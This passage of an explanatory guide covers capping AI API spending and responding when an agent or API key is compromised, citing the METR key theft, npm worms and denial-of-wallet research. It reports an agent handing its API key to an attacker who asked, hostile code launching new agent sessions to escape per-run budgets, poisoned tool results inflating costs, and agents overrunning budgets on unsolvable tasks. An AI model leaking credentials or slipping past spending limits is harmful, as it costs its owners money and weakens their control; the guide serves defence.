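A provider has to add up the charges before it can tell that an account has reached its limit. Meanwhile, the thief keeps spending:

loss beyond the cap ≈ spending rate × delay

At the Mexican firm's rate, ten minutes would cost about $286. If a thief ran up $1 million in an eight-hour night, or $125,000 an hour, ten minutes would cost about $20,800.

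| Delay | At $1,715 an hour | At $125,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $286 | $20,800 |
| 1 hour | $1,715 | $125,000 |
| 24 hours | $41,200 | $3 million |

The total loss is this amount plus whatever was left under the cap. With a $150 cap and a ten-minute delay, Mara could lose up to about $436 at the lower rate. At the higher rate, she would lose nearly $21,000. Lowering the cap to $50 would make almost no difference, so she would need to slow the spending down.

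A rate limit restricts how much an agent or a thief can spend in a few minutes. On its lowest standard tier, Anthropic allows 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Opus 5.5. If a model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, using that full allowance costs $20 a minute, or $200 in ten minutes. If Mara limits her agent's workspace to 100,000 input and 10,000 output tokens a minute, the ten-minute total falls to $7.50. The real maximum is somewhat higher, because input that Anthropic reads from its cache costs money but doesn't count towards the limit. A thief could also use several models at once if each has its own limit.

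Anthropic also has "ramp limits", which restrict how quickly an account's use of a model can grow. They would slow a theft at first, but they rise with usage.

### Choosing a cap from normal use

Suppose Mara's coding agent has cost between $40 and $90 a month this year. She should base her cap on the busiest month, because a cap based on the average would regularly stop her work. A cap of $150 leaves room for a month busier than any so far, and alerts at $75 and $120 give her time to find out why spending is high. She also has to ask whether she could afford to lose the $150 plus any charges during the delay before the cap stops traffic. She might lose the $150 twice, because a theft that starts on the last evening of the month can use up the next month's allowance as well.

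The cap can be this low only if the agent has its own project. Suppose Mara also runs a shopping assistant on her website, for up to $400 a month, and some experiments for $20. If all three shared a project, the cap would have to be about $750. A thief with the agent's key could spend all of it, which would also stop the shopping assistant. With separate projects, the theft stops at about $150 and the shopping assistant keeps running.

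To have its own spending limit, an agent needs its own project, not just its own key. Gemini API keys have no spending limits of their own, and all keys in a project count towards the same cap. OpenAI's hard limits also apply to projects and organisations. On Anthropic's platform, each agent needs its own workspace, other than the default one.

Companies can set spending limits over shorter periods. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a company-run gateway that limits each developer's spending by day, week or month and checks the limit on every request. With a $10 daily limit, an overnight loop costs $10, or $20 if it runs past the daily reset.

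Spending records are a better guide for setting a limit than the agent's own estimate. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real coding problems, four times each, and asked models to predict their token use beforehand. The predictions were too low for every model, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. On average, the most expensive run of a problem used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and the largest difference was 30-fold.

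Changing the agent or the model can matter even more. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), a benchmark for improving the quality of existing code, average use ranged from 327,000 tokens per repetition for one combination of agent and model to 50.7 million for Claude Code. After either change, Mara should therefore watch her spending closely for a few weeks before settling on a new cap.

### Overspending without a thief

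Agents often keep working on problems they fail to solve. Bai and colleagues compared 230 problems that every model solved with 100 that none did. The models generally used more tokens on the unsolved problems, and Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more per problem. In expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Among repeated runs of the same problem, accuracy stopped improving at moderate cost, so ending an unusually expensive run probably sacrifices little accuracy.

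A limit on turns (rounds of model request and tool call) is effective because each request resends the history. In the earlier example, fifty requests used 2.95 million tokens. Twenty-five would use 850,000, or 71% less, though caching reduces the difference in cost. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) cites a study in which limiting turns cut costs by 24 to 68% and had little effect on how many problems the agents solved.

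Agents that start other agents can multiply the bill. If a main agent and five helpers each have a $5 budget, they can spend $30 between them, so a single budget should cover the whole group. It also has to be large enough for the job, or most of the money may go to runs that never finish. *OpenCollab* (2026) tested teams of coding agents with different token allowances. With the smallest allowance, 92% of the runs ended because the agent in charge had used up its tokens, and 8% finished. With the largest, a third of the runs continued until they hit the time limit, which is a reason to set a time limit too.

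An outsider can also use a denial-of-wallet attack to make a victim pay for useless computing without stealing anything. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents that used an outside service the attacker controlled. The service returned plausible but bloated results that encouraged further requests. Because the harness kept those results in the history, the victim paid for them again at every step.

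The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, about 136 times as much as the most expensive normal one, which cost $0.025. An owner still might not notice $3.40 unless it happened in hundreds of automated sessions. The study also reports that one session's total input reached 14,293 times the size of its first request, but this figure is less informative because the total grows in any long session.

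Deleting old results would avoid the repeated charges, but the agents then completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. When the harness shortened the results instead, they completed 10 with one provider's model and 11 with another's. Zhang and colleagues also built into the harness limits on prompt size, growth, repeated calls and total spending. In replays, these limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks. Of 95 randomly chosen public code repositories for connecting agents to tools, only 17 had any safeguard of this kind, and only one limited cost.

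### Budgets around a single run

Claude Code's non-interactive mode has options that limit turns and cost, and Linux's `timeout` command adds a time limit:

```
timeout 30m claude -p --max-turns 40 --max-budget-usd 5 "Fix the failing tests"
```

This run ends after 30 minutes, 40 turns or about $5, whichever comes first. The limits cover only this run, so if hostile code starts another session, as it did in one of Rehberger's August tests, the new session won't have them.

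It is safer to enforce the budget in a proxy that all the agent's requests have to pass through. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, describe one that avoids the billing delay:

1. Before sending a request, the proxy works out the most it could cost, by counting the input tokens and adding the maximum allowed output.
2. It sets that amount aside from the budget, or refuses the request if too little remains.
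3. After the reply, it records the actual cost and returns the rest to the budget.

Each part of the job gets its spending allowance once. An agent that fails can retry only from a small shared reserve, so restarting or renaming a subtask doesn't increase the budget. In simulated customer-service tests, an agent using one model completed 76% of normal tasks with or without these controls. Using another model, it completed 86% with them and 83% without. Average token use changed by less than 2%. Coding jobs are harder to divide into parts with predictable costs, so the controls may interfere more with them.

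A simpler proxy can at least slow a loop down. An answer in *How to get set Bedrock granular cost controls limits*, an AWS forum thread, suggests allowing about 20 calls a minute. None of these budgets affects a thief who copies the key and sends requests directly to the provider. Mara needs the provider's hard limit to stop those requests.

### When a hard limit does harm

A hard limit stops traffic whether the spending comes from a thief or from real customers. If Mara's shop gets a burst of publicity, the cap might switch off her shopping assistant on its busiest day. OpenAI warns that its hard limits can interrupt production traffic. An attacker who can send the assistant questions could also take it offline deliberately, by sending enough to use up the month's allowance.

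When spending reaches AWS's new project limit, AWS stops everything in the project, not just the models, and permanently deletes the project's data if nobody acts within 90 days. To make accidental stops less likely, AWS rejects any limit below $20 or its own estimate of likely spending, whichever is greater. An optional control acts about four days earlier on the most expensive resources, but AWS warns that this control can delete the weights of a customised Bedrock model. Owners should make sure they can retrain the model before turning the control on.

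The usual compromise is to set low hard limits on coding agents and experiments, where a stop sets work back a few hours. The production service gets its own project with a much higher limit, a rate limit, and alerts that reach someone who can respond, even at night. Having no hard limit would be risky for a company as small as the Mexican firm.

Spending limits can also block models in stages. The software company Jamf tracks each engineer's daily spending on Bedrock. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Tokenomics at scale*, Jamf blocks the most expensive model at 80% of the daily budget and the next most expensive at 100%, while a cheap model stays available. Engineers can keep working, but the cheap model still costs money, so a final limit is still needed.

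### Testing with a very small cap

The test below uses OpenAI's controls and should cost no more than $3.

1. Mara creates a test project with its own key. She sets its monthly limit to $1 and turns on "Enforce a hard limit".
2. She sends small requests one at a time, at a rate of about ten cents a minute. Sending many at once would make the overrun larger.
3. Soon after she has spent $1, the requests should fail with the code `project_spend_limit_exceeded`. The code `credit_balance_exhausted`, or a rate-limit error, would mean that something else stopped them. If they still work at $3, she should stop and treat the limit as an alert.
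4. Once the billing page is up to date, she divides the overrun by her spending rate to estimate the delay. A total of $1.60 would mean about six minutes.
5. She sends one request with the shopping assistant's key. It should work, because that key belongs to another project.
6. She starts her coding agent with the test key and checks that it reports the error and exits. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* explains that retrying won't restore access, so an agent that keeps trying needs a limit on retries.

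The error that confirms a spending limit is working differs by service. A Claude request over a workspace limit normally returns an HTTP 400 error that mentions the "specified workspace API usage limits". With the Bedrock template, calls should fail with `AccessDeniedException`, though possibly not until the next day.

On Google Cloud, the cap's status changes to "Enforced". Mara has to lift the cap before she can edit it, and a lifted cap doesn't trigger again that month unless she raises the amount. If she wants to keep using the project after the test, she should replace the $1 with her real limit straight away.

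## Responding when an agent or a key is compromised

A spending limit caps how much a thief can spend, but someone still has to notice the theft, shut the thief out and find out what else they took. At METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a thief used a stolen key for three weeks in March 2026. In August, METR (2026) published an account of how the theft happened, why nobody noticed and what the organisation did next.

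### Three weeks at METR

A METR researcher was running agents on a personal machine rented from Amazon and controlling them through a web app. The app was deliberately on the public internet but behind a Google login. It was "vibe-coded", meaning an AI model had written it from the researcher's descriptions. A flaw silently turned off the login check, and for several days anyone could open the app.

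METR suspects the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested language models or agents. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key and got it, without needing a hostile download. They also added their own login key to the machine so they could return.

Over the three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, or roughly $1,190 an hour. That hourly rate was lower than at the Mexican firm, but the spending lasted more than ten times as long. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes the figure as their commercial value rather than a direct loss.

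METR gives three reasons why it didn't notice:

- **Heavy use was normal.** Its evaluations use huge numbers of tokens, and its staff were used to seeing strange errors, including false warnings about rate limits.
- **The dashboard was incomplete.** It didn't show all users the requests that had exceeded a rate limit.
- **Nothing capped the key.** Free credits had no natural spending ceiling, and at the time there was no way to set a limit on a key of this kind.

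The first problem is the hardest to fix, because an alert set above METR's normal use might never have gone off. METR discovered the theft only when it realised that the extra use didn't belong to any evaluation. The key was for its general account for public models, so a separate key for this researcher's agents would probably have made the increase much easier to see.

A month before the theft, METR (2026) had described strong controls on its computers, including a list of programs allowed to run and a rule that most services accept logins only from approved devices. The stolen key was on a personal machine that those controls didn't cover.

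Once it had traced the theft to that machine, METR responded as follows:

1. It revoked (cancelled) all of the researcher's access.
2. It stopped the rented machine and copied its disk.
3. It replaced every credential on the machine.
4. It copied and then wiped the researcher's laptop.
5. It told the AI company that had supplied the credits, and kept it informed.
6. Its security consultancy, Calif, checked the findings and made its own assessment. METR also searched for further damage, partly with agents, and found none beyond the one stolen key.

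After the theft, METR clarified its rules on keeping its credentials on outside machines and started requiring a security review before researchers put apps online. It expanded its monitoring, reduced false alarms and added spend alerts where it could. It has since started monitoring for unusual use of its keys. The rules and the review matter most because they could have prevented the theft, whereas a spend alert would only have shortened it.

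In May, METR turned off nearly all its public services after a tip that attackers were targeting it. A few days later it restored one without noticing a bug that could expose unpublished evaluation data. An independent researcher found the bug, and METR saw no evidence that the attackers had exploited it. Still, a service should stay off until someone has checked it for faults, even if the attack seems to be over.

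### Signals to watch and logs to keep

| Signal | Where to look | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from new network addresses | The provider's or proxy's request log | The developer is travelling or has changed networks |
| Unfamiliar models, or an AI service nobody meant to turn on | The usage page and the cloud account's activity log | An update changed the agent's default model |
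| Use at night | Usage by the hour | A scheduled job or a long agent run |
| Many tiny requests, or a jump in refused ones | The request log | A faulty program that keeps retrying |
| Unexpected outgoing connections | The firewall's or sandbox proxy's log | A package is downloading a component it needs |
| New login keys, API keys or user accounts | The machine and every online account | A colleague added them |
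| Alerts or logging turned off | Account settings and the activity log | Someone is doing maintenance |

Tiny requests are an early sign that a key has been stolen. In 2024, the security company Sysdig described thieves who sent just enough requests to learn what a stolen key could do and how much it could use, and who checked the account's logging settings to avoid detection later. Outgoing connections need the most attention while packages are installing. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, also recommends watching for unexpected programs that start during an install.

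The first warning of a compromise may come from outside the organization. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an AI provider alerted the software company Comet to unusual activity before Comet found that an intruder had taken 29 keys. Such warnings help only if someone reads them. A security researcher told Cline, which makes a coding agent, about a serious flaw on 1 January 2026, but the company didn't act until he published it on 9 February.

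Most of these signals are visible only if the right logs already exist. CISA's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory from five countries, recommends keeping logs for at least a year and sending copies to another machine. A separate copy matters because hostile code with the developer's rights can often delete the local one. A developer like Mara needs records of:

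- requests for each API key, with the time, the model and, if possible, the network address;
- the agent's sessions, including the pages it read and the commands it ran;
- outgoing connections from the machine;
- logins to her online accounts, and changes to their keys, users and billing settings.

She also needs an up-to-date list of every credential the machine can reach. Without it, she'd have to reconstruct the list during the emergency and would probably miss something.

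### Why stopping the agent or deleting one key is not enough

METR's attacker had a copy of the API key and a login key for the rented machine. Stopping the agent would have left both keys working. Deleting the API key would have stopped the spending, but the attacker could still have logged in and taken the replacement key.

Hostile code can also set itself up to run again later. In May 2026, a worm (a program that spreads itself) added itself to the settings of Claude Code and VS Code, and according to the security company Akamai, it remained there after the developer uninstalled the infected package. In August, another worm spread through keyv and cacheable, two groups of widely used npm packages. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) warns that some infected project folders ran the worm as soon as someone opened them in an editor or a coding agent. An engineer could therefore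 start the worm by opening a folder to investigate the attack, so nobody should use their everyday agent to inspect a suspicious project.

A thief who gets into a cloud account may create a new user, and deleting the stolen key removes neither that user nor any keys the user has. Red Sky Alliance describes an intruder who created a new user, subscribed to models and ran them at the victim's expense. In attacks of this type, the intruder typically also creates a long-term key for the new user.

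An owner who tries to replace every credential can easily miss one. Cline started replacing its publishing credentials within 30 minutes of a researcher's disclosure, but it deleted the wrong npm access token, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026). The npm page it checked afterward showed no active access tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one. Eight days later, someone used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that installed an extra program on users' machines. The program was harmless, but the attacker could have chosen a harmful one. Cline now tests old credentials to make sure they no longer work.

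Aqua Security had a worse experience with Trivy, its free security scanner. Attackers stole a powerful access token in late February 2026, and the Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used their remaining access to publish malicious versions of Trivy. The team contained that attack within about three hours, but Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the attackers were back on 22 March. Debian's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) explains that replacing the credentials took a few days, so one way the attackers could have kept their access was by using a credential that still worked to steal the new ones.

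### The order of response

The following order combines METR's response with the official guidance and Marinho's advice:

1. **Isolate the machine and stop the agent.** Disconnect the machine from every network but leave it switched on, because its memory may hold evidence. An agent that relies on a remote model stops working too. An agent on a rented machine has to be stopped, and its connections blocked, from the hosting company's control page. The owner should do this without the agent's help, since auto mode has blocked Claude's own attempts to clean up.
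2. **Revoke the API key at the provider.** Use a different, clean device. Isolation can't recover a key that has already left, and in the Devin test secrets could leave within milliseconds.
3. **Preserve evidence.** Export the online logs and copy the machine's disk before deleting or repairing anything.
4. **Replace every credential the machine could reach.** Revoke all the old ones in one sitting, and keep the new ones off the affected machine.
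5. **Look for access left behind.** Check for new users, keys, login sessions, scheduled programs and changes to the agent's or editor's settings.
6. **Rebuild the machine.** Wipe it and reinstall from a trusted source, because a list of known malicious files may be incomplete.
7. **Tell the provider and dispute the charges.** Send the first message as soon as the key is off, even if the later steps are unfinished.

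Steps 1 and 2 can conflict with the instinct to cancel everything immediately. The May worm checked every minute whether a stolen access token still worked. If the developer revoked the token, the worm deleted everything in their home folder, according to Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, which draws on the company's own response. The August worm had a similar trap, but the attacker could choose what the trap did. According to Marinho, isolating the machine is safe in the August case because the trap needs a response from GitHub to go off.

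Marinho recommends removing the worm before revoking any credentials. *Keyv npm Worm Poisoned 444 Packages* (Smith, 2026) gives the same advice and adds that the credentials should be replaced on a clean device. The five-country advisory also warns against resetting credentials too early, because an intruder who notices may switch to other credentials or do more damage.

But waiting is expensive when a thief is running models on an uncapped account. At the Mexican firm's rate, each minute costs about $29, so a four-hour clean-up would cost almost $6,900. The traps described above watched GitHub access tokens, not model keys. It therefore seems right to revoke the model key as soon as the machine is offline. The other credentials can be revoked at the same time if the machine will stay offline until someone wipes it and there is no chance that another machine is infected. Otherwise, Marinho's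 order is safer.

Evidence can also disappear. The August worm deleted its trap after 24 hours, including a record of when the infection started. METR stopped its rented machine before copying the disk. Stopping a machine preserves its files but normally loses the contents of its memory. That loss probably mattered little after three weeks, but it could matter more in an attack that began an hour ago.

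When a build system is compromised, CISA's *Supply Chain Compromises Impact Nx Console and GitHub Repositories* (2026) recommends replacing every secret the system could access and reviewing its logs and the affected developers' machines. A temporary build machine may be deleted before anyone investigates, but the secrets it received still need replacing.

### Mara's first hour

Suppose Mara has set her $150 spending cap but hasn't yet moved Claude Code into the Docker sandbox. Claude Code ran overnight in her ordinary terminal, so it could access all five of her credentials. At 7:00 she sees an alert that spending has passed $120. The usage page on her tablet shows requests since 4:00 for a model she never uses.

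| Time | What Mara does | Why she does it then |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | Turns off the laptop's Wi-Fi and unplugs its network cable, but leaves it on | This stops Claude and any program that is still sending data |
| 7:03 | Uses the tablet to revoke the model API key, then checks that nobody has raised the cap | The thief is spending now |
| 7:07 | Exports the usage records and takes screenshots of the keys and users in each account | The next steps will change these pages |
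| 7:15 | Revokes the npm, cloud and GitHub credentials, and changes the live database's password | Any credential left active could help the thief steal its replacement |
| 7:30 | Signs out all other sessions and looks for new users, login keys, npm releases and AI services | The thief may have created another way in |
| 7:42 | Compares the revoked credentials with her list and checks the model's usage again | She may have revoked the wrong one, or the provider may still be accepting the old key |
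| 7:50 | Reports the theft to the provider, disputes the charges and asks it to keep its logs | Support may take days to reply |
| 7:57 | Writes down what she saw and did, with times | She'll need this for the dispute and the investigation |

At 7:15 she starts with the npm access token, because a thief could use it to infect other people's machines. The cloud administrator's key comes next, since a thief could run up a much larger bill with it than with the capped model key. Changing the database password may take her shop offline for a few minutes until she updates the server, but that is better than leaving customer data exposed.

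The second usage check is needed because revoking a key may not take effect immediately. HackingPassion's *API-Security* reported in May 2026 that deleted Google API keys kept working for about 23 minutes. At the Mexican firm's rate, that would add about $657. If Mara still sees new requests at 7:42, she should shut down the whole project and tell the provider. The usage page may lag, so she should check when each request was made, not when it appeared on the page.

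Her report to the provider should include the key's name or last few characters, the time of the first strange request, the models involved and the time she revoked the key. It should never include the full key. She can't count on a refund, but clear records will help her explain which requests weren't hers.

The laptop stays offline after the first hour. Mara, or a specialist if the stakes justify the cost, copies its disk and uses the agent's session records to look for the page or package that started the attack. She then wipes the laptop and restores her code from a version saved before the attack began. Before opening the project in an editor or agent, she reviews any later changes she wants to keep, including changes to settings files. She puts the new credentials behind the Docker proxy instead of back in her terminal.

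She should keep checking her accounts for at least a few weeks. The credential that Cline missed caused no visible trouble for eight days, and Trivy's attackers published their malicious release 18 days after the incomplete replacement of its credentials.
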